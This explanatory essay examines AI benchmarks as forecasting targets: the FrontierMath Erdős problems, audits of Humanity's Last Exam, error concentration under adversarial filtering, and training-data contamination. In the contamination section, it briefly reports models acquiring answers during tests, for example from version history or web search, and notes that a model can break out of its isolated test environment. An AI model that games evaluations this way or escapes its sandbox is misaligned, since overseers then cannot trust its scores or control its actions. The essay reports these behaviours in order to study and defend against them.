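By 2026 AI systems were solving some problems that mathematicians had not solved. Many were posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who left behind hundreds. Quanta Magazine reports that on 1 August OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by Astra, then unreleased, including solutions to three Erdős problems.

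Announcements that AI has solved an open problem are hard to turn into a forecast target because they report successes but not failed attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies often don't disclose these failures, or the cost and human help behind the successes. The benchmark in their paper sets the problems and the budget in advance, so every model attempts the same problems under the same conditions.

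Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős problems, chose those he considered most difficult and interesting from the 652 that were open in August 2026. A problem qualified only if a solution found by a person would be worth publishing in a leading journal. The choice was personal, as he admits, and it favours his own subjects. For example, seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum.

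The next step was to state each problem in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The benchmark has 68 such statements, covering 65 problems. Volunteers and researchers had already written 50 of them for Formal Conjectures, a library that Google DeepMind maintains. Epoch AI had AI systems write the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them.

A model has to prove either the statement or its negation, so no one needs to know in advance which is true. A program called Comparator checks that the model has proved exactly the stated conjecture, without added assumptions, and then rechecks the whole proof in Lean. Each model gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 in computing costs and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

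Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 statements, a score of 3%, and the other four models settled none. Astra's solutions cost $218 and $247 and took 15 and 16 hours.

The budget affected the score even in this first run. Astra's prices weren't public yet, so the software charged it at another model's rates, and it could spend nearly twice the limit. It used the extra money to disprove a conjecture that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. The conjecture is about sets of *n* whole numbers in which no two different subsets add up to the same total. The first *n* powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) form such a set, and the largest of them is 2^(*n*−1). Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. Adamczewski and Bloom left Astra's solution out of the score because it cost $405 at the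 true prices. Including it would have raised the score from 3% to 4.4%.

### Seventeen solutions, and a score of 3%

Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different software. These settled three more statements, including Erdős's first serious problem, for a total of five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining statements produced nothing.

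By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been settled, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which separates official runs from Epoch AI's other attempts and from work done elsewhere, with or without AI. Two were settled in Astra's official run and three in the additional attempts announced in September. OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs in October settled many of the problems at once and probably accounts for most of the other 12, though Epoch AI may have solved some in later runs.

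A forecast about this dataset could therefore refer to either of two very different measures. People and models have together settled 25% of the problems, while Astra's official score is 3%. The share settled can rise because a company spends an undisclosed sum on a model that nobody else can use, or because a mathematician has a good idea. The official score measures what a model can do on its own for $300, and it changes only when Epoch AI runs another test.

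### What the design gains and loses

FrontierMath Erdős cannot have FrontierMath's main fault in the same form, because it has no secret answers for an author to get wrong. Its Lean statements could still contain errors. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) acknowledges that Epoch's staff aren't Lean experts and that they were seeking further review. A faulty statement might well be easier to settle than the real conjecture, and the mistake would then raise the score instead of lowering it. But the statements are public, so anyone who knows Lean can look for such mistakes.

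The design also leaves plenty of room for scores to rise, but nobody has shown that a perfect score is possible. Every sound problem commissioned for FrontierMath had an author who could solve it, whereas an Erdős problem may remain unsolved for another 50 years, and a few might be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms. The highest attainable score is therefore unknown, though for a different reason than in the original FrontierMath.

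These problems also can't have a human baseline in the usual sense. Because they were selected for being unsolved, mathematicians have scored zero on them over several decades, which is little help in estimating how an expert with 72 hours would compare with a model. The builders can't reliably rank the problems by difficulty either. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solvable with a small variation on a known method that everybody happened to miss.

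All this makes the score hard to extrapolate. Four models scored zero, so the past results contain no trend and don't show how close the models are to solving a problem. As with MATH in 2021, a forecast from so low a score needs a very wide distribution. Some problems are also linked, so one proof can settle several. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colours are needed to paint a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has a separate statement for each. A proof that it is 5 would settle all three and could add 4.4 points at once.

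A broader choice of problems would have given forecasters a more useful starting point. Bloom deliberately left out the obscure ones, many of which have turned out to be easy. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project by Tsoukalas and colleagues, who ran a proof-writing system on all 353 Erdős statements then available in Formal Conjectures and settled nine. One important result matters more to a mathematician than nine obscure ones, but forecasters could use easier problems to see whether models are improving before they can solve the famous ones.

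The dataset also becomes less useful as proofs are published, because later models may learn them in training. No model that Epoch AI had tested by the end of October had training data recent enough for this to matter. When it tests one that does, Epoch AI can keep the comparison fair by dropping the solved problems and scoring models on the rest. Dropping all 17 would leave 51 problems, on which Astra's official score would be zero, and would remove the only progress the official runs had recorded.

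A low score may also reflect the work of writing the proof in Lean. When an OpenAI model solved another famous Erdős problem, about distances between points in the plane, the ordinary proof took 18 pages. The Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that was missing from Lean's library. A model with a $300 limit could therefore have the right idea but fail to complete the Lean proof.

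### Other ways to get checkable answers

Epoch AI's other set of unsolved problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, avoids Lean by using problems whose solution is an object that is hard to find but easy to check. One asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Nobody has found one, but a computer could check a proposed grid almost instantly. Epoch AI explains that most of the project's money goes to mathematicians because each problem needs its own checking program.

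These programs reintroduce some of the risk of a faulty answer key. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because their checkers might have missed correct solutions. It also estimates that between 10% and 40% of the set is unsolvable, so the highest possible score could be as low as 60%. A problem might ask for a matrix that doesn't exist, for example, and the program can check a matrix but not a proof that there isn't one. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), models get four runs at each problem, and a solution counts towards the main results only after a mathematician has confirmed it.

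First Proof, a separate project that Adamczewski and Bloom discuss, uses problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not yet published, so each is known to be solvable and its solution isn't online. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems, and at least one system passed on seven. However, thirty referees had to judge the 39 submissions by hand, and the organisers would need to repeat that work for every new model, which would make a yearly score laborious to obtain.

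MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, applies a similar idea to software. On an Epoch AI podcast, Tom Adamczewski explained that a model receives the instructions for an existing program and a copy it can run, but not the source code, and has to write a new program that behaves identically. The original program serves as the answer key, and its existence shows that the task is possible. The builders can choose programs of any size, from ten lines to tens of millions, which provides the wide range of difficulty that a long-range forecast needs.

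Even so, many of the early tasks were saturated before MirrorCode came out. For the hardest task that models could definitely complete, the original program was about 16,000 lines long. Adamczewski guessed the task would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI, but he has no measurements to support that, so the benchmark still lacks a human baseline. His colleague Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking, recommends trying a few of the hardest tasks on current models before spending months on the rest.

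## Crowd-sourced datasets and their errors

The builders of a crowd-sourced dataset take questions from a large group of people they mostly don't know, whereas Epoch AI picked the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath. The contributors may be online workers paid per question, volunteers, or experts who answer an open call. The reward scheme matters as much as who writes the questions. Workers on a flat fee tend to write whatever is quickest. Contributors who can win a prize only if current models fail will look for questions that models fail, which include questions whose answer key is wrong.

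### Earlier crowds

In 2015 Bowman and colleagues at Stanford released SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 pairs of sentences. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, read the caption of a photograph and wrote one sentence that had to be true, one that might be true and one that had to be false. Models had to classify each sentence as one of these three types. Three years later, Gururangan and colleagues found that a simple program could classify about 67% of the sentences correctly without seeing the captions, compared with about a third by guessing. This was possible because the workers had fallen into habits. For example, many wrote false sentences by saying that nobody was there or that the people in the photograph were asleep. A forecast of the SNLI score was therefore partly a forecast of how well models would learn these habits.

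One response was to have workers try to write examples that a model would get wrong. For Adversarial NLI (Nie et al., 2020), a worker wrote a sentence and immediately saw whether the model had misclassified it. If it had, other workers checked that the intended label was right. The researchers then trained a stronger model and repeated the process, for three rounds in total. The Dynabench website (Kiela et al., 2021) extended this method to other language tasks.

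BIG-bench (2022) offered contributors authorship of the paper instead of a fee. Researchers submitted whole tasks through the code-sharing site GitHub, and about 450 people contributed 204 tasks. An open call like this brings in subjects that no single team would think of, but the tasks differ so much in size and difficulty that an average score across them is hard to interpret.

These projects changed several things at once, so they can't show which changes helped. In 2021, Nangia and colleagues compared different rules by having a separate group of workers write multiple-choice reading questions under each. Asking the workers to justify their answers in writing didn't make the questions harder. The questions did get harder when workers received training and comments from experts, and only those the experts approved were kept on. This benefit disappeared when other workers replaced the experts.

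GPQA, the graduate-level science test from earlier sections, came out in 2023 and was the most carefully built of the group. Its builders paid specialists in biology, physics and chemistry to write the questions. Two other specialists in the same field then tried each question without seeing the answer, as did three skilled people from other fields, who could search the web for as long as they liked. Writers earned one bonus when the specialists agreed with the key and another when the outsiders failed, which encouraged them to write hard questions with correct answers. The specialists scored about 65% and the outsiders about 34%, according to *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which describes software for running many benchmarks. Companies usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset.

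The specialists' score of 65% is ambiguous, because they may have answered about a third of the questions wrong or the answer key may have been wrong on some of them. But the builders at least knew before release which questions to recheck.

### How Humanity's Last Exam came together

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) came from the largest open call to experts so far. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, asked for questions in September 2024 and published the exam in January 2025. Nearly 1,000 people from 50 countries contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025). The prize pool was $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become an author of the paper.

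A contributor submitted a question, an answer and a worked solution. Before any person read the question, the website tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two more OpenAI models if it had no image. A question with an exact answer could go forward only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could go forward if at most one model answered correctly, since that model might have guessed. Keeping only the items that current models fail is called *adversarial filtering*. The website logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

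People with graduate degrees in the relevant field then reviewed the questions in two rounds. In the first, each question received one to three reviews, and its author could improve it in response. In the second, the organisers and the best first-round reviewers chose which questions to keep. According to the first-round instructions, reviewing a question would take an estimated three to five minutes. Reviewers had to check that the answer was plausible, but they didn't have to confirm it if that would take more than five minutes. The scoring guide gave the highest marks to difficult, graduate-level questions. A reviewer who doubted an answer could mark it "unsure", but a plausible wrong answer to an impressive question had a good chance of passing review.

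The problem was partly how the organisers used their reviewers' time. They spread it over all the candidate questions, most of which never appeared in the exam. At three to five minutes each, between 13,000 and 39,000 first-round reviews would take 650 to 3,250 hours. In 2,500 hours, a second expert could have spent an hour on each question in the exam.

After release, the organisers offered the public rewards for reporting errors until 21 March 2025. They also looked for questions that a model could answer only with a search engine, and removed those that were easy to look up. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) records that they replaced some of the deleted questions from a reserve and fixed the exam at 2,500 questions on 3 April. Models scored about the same on the new version as on the old one. The organisers also keep a private set of questions to detect models that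 have been fitted to the public ones.

### From 8% to about 50%

The best model in the original filter, o1, scored 8.0% on the finished exam. OpenAI's o3-mini, which can't read images, scored 13.4% on the 86% of questions that are text-only. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that a model would pass 50% by the end of 2025. This was nearly right, since the highest score as of 12 February 2026 was 48.4%, by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026).

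In September 2026 the exam's makers released HLE-Diamond, a refined selection of 1,000 of its questions, and some later results come from this smaller set. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 80.2% on it and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 72.2%. A chart showing a rise from 48.4% to 80.2% would reflect both better models and better questions, as the charts of SWE-bench and FrontierMath did.

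Live Science also says that human experts score around 90% in their own fields, but that figure is hard to accept as a human baseline. If experts disagree with the answer key on 15% of the questions, the lowest published estimate, they can't score much above 85%.

### Three audits with different answers

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents to search the scientific literature, noticed errors in Humanity's Last Exam while testing one of its agents on it. In July 2025, it published an audit of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the audit used human review and AI analysis to compare the answers with published research. FutureHouse concluded that 29% of the answers, give or take 3.7 points, conflicted with the literature. It also released a smaller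 set of questions that passed its checks.

Before release, the makers had experts from leading American universities audit 200 questions, used the results to find and fix similar problems throughout the exam, and then had another 200 audited. Question writers could reply to any criticism. The makers estimated the final rate of expert disagreement at 15.4%. With a sample of 200, sampling error alone makes that estimate uncertain by about five percentage points in either direction. After FutureHouse's report, they reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and found disagreement on about 18%.

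The third and largest audit came from Alibaba. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts check every question, answer and worked solution. They also gave models eight attempts at each question to see whether any would reach the listed answer. A second group of experts then approved 668 questions unchanged. For the others, two teams independently proposed repairs that preserved what the question was meant to test, and a final expert chose between the proposals or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed in the dataset, labelled "uncertain".

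| Audit | Questions covered | What counted against a question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Answer conflicts with published research | 29% |
| Phan and colleagues, before release | Sample of the whole exam | Experts disagree with the key after the author's reply | 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues, after release | Biology, chemistry and health | Disagreement after review by several experts | About 18% |
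| Phan and colleagues, after release | The same questions | Any one reviewer disagrees | 25% |
| Zhai and colleagues | Whole exam | Question, answer or worked solution needed an edit | 46%, with another 28% uncertain |

Much of the gap between FutureHouse's estimate and the makers' comes from how they count errors. The makers' 18% rises to 25%, about the bottom of FutureHouse's range, if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count an answer as wrong. Phan and colleagues defend the stricter rule by pointing to cases where one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter and the others didn't. They add that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, which the literature may not cover, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

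These are good reasons not to treat every objection as an error, but they don't show that every disputed question is sound. The dataset's makers required answers that are unambiguous and accepted by experts in the field. If a competent specialist studies a question and still rejects the answer, the question has probably failed that requirement, even if its author turns out to be right. It is also a bad question to use in a forecast, because a model that gives the specialist's answer will be marked wrong.

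The figures from Zhai and colleagues look far worse than the others mostly because of how the audit defined its categories. A question could be placed in the revised group because of a flaw in its worked solution, which nobody uses for grading. The uncertain group contains questions that the auditors couldn't settle, many of them in engineering and the humanities, where they attempted no repairs. The 668 include only questions with positive evidence in their favour. The audit therefore doesn't imply that only 27% of the exam is sound.

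Their paper doesn't give a comparable figure, but its results imply one. Correcting the questions raised GPT-5.2's score by 38.04 points on the text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, and by 9.95 points on all the text-only questions. If the score on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed questions made up 9.95/38.04, or 26%, of the text-only questions. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models in the paper's table, and 24% and 29% for the other two. Some of the changes only repaired a formula or a unit, so the share of questions with wrong answers is probably somewhat lower, which would put it between the makers' figure for the whole exam and FutureHouse's figure for chemistry and biology.

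In all five subjects where they made repairs, Zhai and colleagues usually changed an answer because it was incorrect. One medical question described a patient with complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements and asked where the damage was. The answer key gave the reticular formation, but the nerve starts in the midbrain. A subtler error concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. If the same model does both jobs, it should accept everything. The key's answer was that it would accept slightly less, because the two jobs use different software routines on the chip, which give slightly different numbers. A reviewer with five minutes might well have found this explanation convincing.

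### What the corrections did to the scores

Here are four of the models that Zhai and colleagues tested, with the percentage each got right before and after the corrections:

| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
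| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The ranking stayed the same, as it did when Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, but the scores rose by roughly 8 to 10 points. A forecast of 48% for Gemini 3 Pro would have been far too high on the original exam but almost exactly right on the corrected one.

The corrections also changed the results on calibration. Models taking HLE state how confident they are in their answers, and in early 2025 Phan and colleagues reported that all the models they tested were badly overconfident. Errors in the answer key caused part of this, because a model that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident when the key is wrong. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and actual success, fell from 63 to 28. It was still 36 on the whole corrected exam,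 so some overconfidence remained.

Zhai and colleagues may have overestimated the gains somewhat, because models helped find the faulty questions and propose new answers. A correction that starts from one model's answer is likely to match other models' answers. Experts made the final decisions, which limits this bias but may not eliminate it.

### How the filter concentrates errors

None of this requires careless contributors, because the filter itself raises the share of wrong keys, as a strong screening model would have done for FrontierMath. Suppose that a share *e* of the submitted questions has a wrong key. Suppose also that the models answer a share *q* of the sound questions correctly, and that they happen to give the listed answer to a wrong-key question with probability *m*. The filter keeps a question only when the models don't give the listed answer. Out of all submissions, it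 keeps *e*(1 − *m*) with wrong keys and (1 − *e*)(1 − *q*) that are sound. The share of wrong keys among the questions it keeps is therefore

*e*(1 − *m*) / [*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *q*)]

Suppose contributors submit 100 questions, five of them with wrong answer keys, and a filter removes every question where the models' answers match the key. If the models never match a wrong key, all five of those questions pass the filter. If the models solve 80% of the other 95, only 19 of those pass. The resulting dataset has 24 questions, and about 21% of them have wrong keys, compared with 5% of the submissions.

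The filter multiplies the ratio of wrong questions to sound ones by (1 − *m*)/(1 − *q*). If *m* is zero, the ratio doubles when the models solve half the sound questions, increases fivefold when they solve 80%, and twentyfold when they solve 95%. In that last case, more than half of the remaining questions would be wrong. Multiple-choice questions reduce the effect a little, because a model can match a wrong answer key by luck. If it does so 20% of the time, the share of wrong questions left in the example falls from 21% to 17%.

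Human review has to undo this before it can improve on the original submissions. In the example, reviewers would have to remove four of the five wrong questions and keep every sound one just to get back to an error rate of 5%.

The numbers for HLE are close to those in the example. About 13,000 of 70,000 attempts (19%) got through. If later review removed sound and unsound questions at the same rate, the makers' error estimate of 15.4% would require wrong answer keys in only about 3% of the attempts, and the Alibaba audit's estimate of 26% would require about 5%. Both are low error rates for experts writing questions at the limit of their knowledge.

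That calculation treats each attempt as a separate question, but a contributor whose question didn't stump the models could change it and try again. This probably makes matters worse, because a contributor who keeps changing a question until the models fail will stop as soon as a change makes the question faulty. The filter also used GPT-4o to check whether an answer matched the key, and according to the reviewers' instructions, this automatic matching sometimes missed correct answers.

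Zhai and colleagues' results suggest that the filter affected which questions ended up in the dataset. With correct keys, GPT-5.2 solved 52.5% of the changed questions but only about 40% of the unchanged ones. Grok 4.1 solved 43% and about 24%, respectively. The faulty questions were apparently easier than the sound ones, as one would expect from the formula, since an easy question could pass the filter only if something was wrong with it. Part of the difference could also be because models helped with the corrections, or because some of the unchanged questions have undetected errors.

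The effect is strongest on tasks that models rarely fail. On 24 November 2026 Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 prompts that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top five models get 96% to 98% of them right on a single attempt. The company also opened a three-week contest with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that defeat leading models (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Suppose that models correctly solve 97% of the simple tasks that contestants try, and that 1% of the tasks have wrong answers in the answer key. About a quarter of the tasks that appear to defeat the models would then be ones with wrong answers in the key.

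The contest can survive that because its tasks are very easy to check. In one published prompt, the task is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, which anyone can do in a few seconds, while almost nobody can check an HLE question that quickly. The checking still has to be thorough, because the prompts come in families of four and the main measure rewards consistent success across a family. If a model has to get all four right, one wrong answer key makes it lose credit for the whole family, which is 1/136 of the score.

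### A starting score that is too low

Adversarial filtering also distorts the trend in scores. Suppose two equally good models each solve 500 of 1,000 sound questions, and 400 of those are the same. If the builders remove every question the first model solves, it scores zero on the remaining 500, while the second model solves 100 of them and scores 20%. Anyone who saw the two scores in order of release would think there had been a large advance.

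The models used to filter HLE's questions scored above zero, because a model may fail a question once and solve it the next time. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6%. About 24% of the questions are multiple choice with at least five options, so someone who guessed on those and left the rest blank could expect up to 4.8%. The filter had selected questions on which these models preferred a particular wrong option, so part of any later rise would just be a return to the level of guessing. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

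It is hard to say how much the filter lowered the score of o1, the strongest model used in it. On the text-only questions, o1 scored 7.8% and o3-mini, which was not used in the filter, scored 13.4%. Nearly all of that gain came from mathematics (18.6% against o1's 7.4%) and physics. In chemistry and the humanities, o3-mini did slightly worse than o1. If the filter had lowered o1's score by many points, o3-mini should have had an advantage in every subject. But o3-mini is a small model and may know less, which could have hidden the advantage.

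In either case the distortion happens once. Every model released after the filter has the same advantage over the models used in it, so a comparison between two later models is fair in this respect. The rise from 13% to 48% is mostly real. A forecaster should leave the filter's models out of the trend and start from the first models not used to build the test. In January 2025 that would have left very few points to fit a trend to.

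### What a crowd can do that a team can't

HLE covers more than 100 subjects. SciTechDaily's *Don’t Panic Yet* (2026) mentions the translation of ancient Palmyrene inscriptions and the sound patterns of Biblical Hebrew, and one sample question is about how many pairs of tendons a small bone supports in hummingbirds. No organisation employs specialists in all these fields, or would know whom to commission for such questions. If a dataset's builders put out an open call, specialists can come to them.

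Crowd-sourcing is also fast. HLE went from announcement to publication in about four months. A team of 20 who each wrote two finished questions a week would have needed more than a year to write its 2,500 questions. Speed matters for a forecast target because models may improve a good deal while the builders are still writing.

A third advantage is that a large crowd has, at least in principle, no single set of habits for a model to learn. SNLI also had many workers, but they all did the same small task under the same time pressure. HLE's contributors worked in different fields and chose their own questions, though some contributed more than others. SciTechDaily reports that one computer scientist wrote 73 of the 2,500 public questions, nearly 3% of the exam and the second-highest total. If a prolific author misunderstands something, the error could appear in many questions.

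People found the errors in HLE quickly because anyone could examine the questions. FutureHouse published its audit six months after the exam came out, whereas Epoch AI took a year and a half to discover how many of the private FrontierMath problems were faulty.

HLE's breadth is valuable to a forecaster only if the forecast is about performance across many subjects. Mathematics makes up 41% of HLE, so the overall score largely measures mathematics, along with a wide range of other subjects. A forecast of AI's ability in chemistry can draw on only about 7% of the questions, or roughly 175, and chemistry is one of the subjects in which FutureHouse found many errors.

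### Repairing the method

The HLE prizes went to the questions that the organisers judged best, after reviews that didn't require anyone to solve them, so an author's prize didn't depend on whether the answer key was correct. The simplest fix is to withhold the prize until someone else has independently reached the same answer. Rewarding agreement alone, however, would encourage easy questions. GPQA dealt with this by basing question writers' bonuses on both specialists' success and outsiders' failure.

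The independent person has to work without seeing the author's answer or solution. Five of the 24 questions that survived the filter are wrong. Suppose that a second specialist solves 65% of the sound questions, about the rate for GPQA, and gives the same wrong answer as the author on 5% of the wrong ones. If the builders keep only the questions on which author and specialist agree, about 12 sound questions and, on average, 0.25 wrong ones remain, so the error rate falls from 21% to 2%.

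This rule also discards nearly seven sound questions, which will tend to be the hardest. That is a serious loss for a forecast several years ahead, which needs questions that models won't solve soon. A better rule is to send disagreements to a third specialist, who sees both solutions without knowing which one is the author's. This keeps more of the hard questions but takes more work per question. If authors and specialists share a misconception, though, adding more blind solvers from the same field won't correct it.

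Builders can save some of that work by changing the order HLE used. A quick review can first discard the dull, ambiguous and unoriginal questions, so that blind solvers work only on the rest. Builders could also plant a few questions whose answers they know to be wrong. If reviewers catch only half of the planted errors, they have probably missed about half of the real ones, provided the planted errors are no easier to spot than the real ones.

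Rewards for finding errors are a useful addition to other checks but a poor substitute for them. HLE's scheme ran for about two months, and FutureHouse and Alibaba still found many mistakes afterwards. A member of the public will notice a badly worded question about a film more readily than a wrong number in an organic chemistry question. A reward scheme would probably work better if it directed people to questions in their own field. Zhai and colleagues made a start on this by labelling each of their 689 uncertain questions with the expertise needed to settle it.

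Models can help decide which questions to check first. One clue is agreement among strong models on an answer that differs from the key, as it was for FrontierMath. Unusually low confidence from every model may also be a sign of bad wording, since the models' average confidence rose by 2 to 11 points on questions whose faulty wording Zhai and colleagues repaired.

Builders can also weaken the filter. Suppose the builders in the example keep the 24 questions that the models failed and add 24 chosen at random from the 76 they solved. Assuming that models never match a wrong key, the added questions all have correct keys, so the error rate halves to about 10%. The models in the filter now score about 50% instead of zero, and older and weaker models will differ in their scores, which gives forecasters a trend. The dataset has less headroom, but it keeps all the hard questions, and the builders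 can report results for the two halves separately.

Dataset builders should make these repairs before release, because later revisions can make forecasts ambiguous. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) now exists in at least six versions: the January 2025 preview, the fixed set of 2,500 questions, HLE-Rolling (which its makers update as people report problems), HLE-Diamond, FutureHouse's selection and Alibaba's revision. Each was probably an improvement in some way, but if someone predicted in early 2025 that models would pass 50% on HLE, it would now be unclear which version should be used to judge the prediction.

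## Keeping the questions out of training data

Humanity's Last Exam published its 2,500 questions, so anyone could look for mistakes in them or train a model on them, whether deliberately or by collecting web pages that quote them. A dataset used as a forecast target has to remain a valid test for years despite this risk, because most of the models that matter to the forecast will come out after the dataset does.

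### How a model can meet a test early

A safeguard that stops one kind of exposure may do nothing about another. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five types of contamination by the safeguard that each one gets past. Applied to Retort, the imaginary chemistry benchmark, they look like this:

| Type | What the model has met | Safeguard that fails | Safeguard that can work |
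|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | A Retort problem, copied, reworded or translated | Deleting exact copies, if the wording has changed | Keeping the problems private |
| Derivative | The journal article behind a problem | Keeping the problems private | Using unpublished sources, or problems that combine several sources |
| Temporal | A later article that reports the answer | Checking the sources used to write the problem | Asking only about things still unknown at the model's training cutoff |
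| Distributional | Hundreds of problems built to the same pattern | Writing new problems after the cutoff | Changing names and numbers, then comparing scores |
| Acquired | The answer, found during the test itself | Every safeguard on training data | Blocking the network, cleaning the files, reading the logs |

Reworded and translated copies of test problems also count as direct contamination, because keeping the problems private would have prevented them. They are harder to detect than exact copies. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which training on reworded test items raised a fairly small model to GPT-4's level.

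Keeping a question private doesn't help if its answer is already published. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a FrontierMath problem that no model had solved before, after apparently finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author didn't know about the preprint. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes another mathematics test whose graders also noticed that models were particularly good at finding obscure references.

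Whether this counts as contamination depends on what the score is meant to measure. Epoch AI lets models look up mathematics papers, so GPT-5.4 Pro broke no rule. Its solution is good evidence that AI can do mathematics when it can consult the literature, but poor evidence that AI can invent the argument itself. Someone forecasting the second ability would have to treat the preprint as a leak.

Models can also find answers during the test. Some programming tasks came with the project's full version history, which included the later human fix. Blocking access to later changes lowered models' scores. A model with web search may find a published answer key even if its training ended before the test came out. In the extreme case, a model can break out of its isolated test environment.

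Developers and testers rarely report what they did about contamination. Angulo and colleagues had two outside readers examine model documentation, benchmark papers and independent evaluations. Only 5% of the 38 documents included in the results fully addressed direct contamination, and none addressed all five types. The exact percentages are uncertain because the readers often disagreed about how to apply the categories, especially when judging whether a model could have acquired answers during a test.

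### Searching the training data

The most direct way to measure contamination is to search the training text for the test questions. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, built an index that makes this practical for tens of terabytes of text. They split each question into overlapping 50-character strings, one starting at each word, and searched for every string. They counted a question as contaminated if at least 80% of its strings appeared anywhere in the text.

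By this measure, DCLM-baseline, a large collection of web text for training language models, contained 27.7% of a sample of 1,000 MMLU questions. The Pile, an older and smaller collection, contained 13.2% of the sample. Xu and colleagues then had a language model sort the matches. Across all the tests they searched for in DCLM-baseline, about 85% of the matched questions appeared with the correct answer and 11% without it. About 1% were false matches, mostly very short questions that also occurred in unrelated text.

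Newer tests had fewer matches at first, but more appeared over time. None of GPQA's 448 questions had a match in DCLM-baseline, whose text runs to 2022. Four had matches in a web crawl from January 2025, and nine did in the next crawl. Questions can get onto the web even if nobody posts the whole dataset, because papers and blogs quote them as examples and online quizzes reuse them. Some test questions also came from the web in the first place. Xu and colleagues found no matches for Humanity's Last Exam, but the exam had only just come out when the crawls took place.

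A match proves only that the question was in the text. For it to affect a score, the developer must have trained on that text, the model must have retained the answer, and the model must have been unable to answer the question otherwise. Suppose that a share *c* of the items has leaked with answers, that the model recalls a leaked answer with probability *r*, and that it would solve a share *a* of the items without help. Its expected score is

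*a* + *c* × *r* × (1 − *a*)

If MMLU is typical of the tests Xu and colleagues searched for, about 23% of its questions were in DCLM-baseline with their answers. A model that could answer 70% of MMLU without having seen the answers would gain at most 7 points from recalling them. A model at 90% would gain at most about 2 points, but one at 10% could gain 21. The same amount of leakage therefore inflates scores most on very hard tests, which forecasters want because they leave room for scores to rise.

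Finding no match for a test's questions in the training data doesn't prove that they are absent. The search misses reworded questions and even copies that differ only in capitalization. Outsiders can't search the training data of most leading models because the companies don't release it.

### Newly written twins

Another approach is to write a new version of an old test and see which models do worse on it. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI created GSM1k, a private set of more than 1,200 school arithmetic problems written by people to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. A model that had learned arithmetic should have done about equally well on both tests.

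Some models scored lower on the twin than on the original. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) cites a fall in accuracy of up to 13% for families such as Mistral. A later version of Zhang and colleagues' paper lowered the maximum to 8%, and the strongest models of the time showed little or no fall. With that many problems on each test, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about three points. A slightly harder twin would also lower scores, but it should affect similar models about equally, so contamination is a more likely explanation when a model's score falls much further than the rest.

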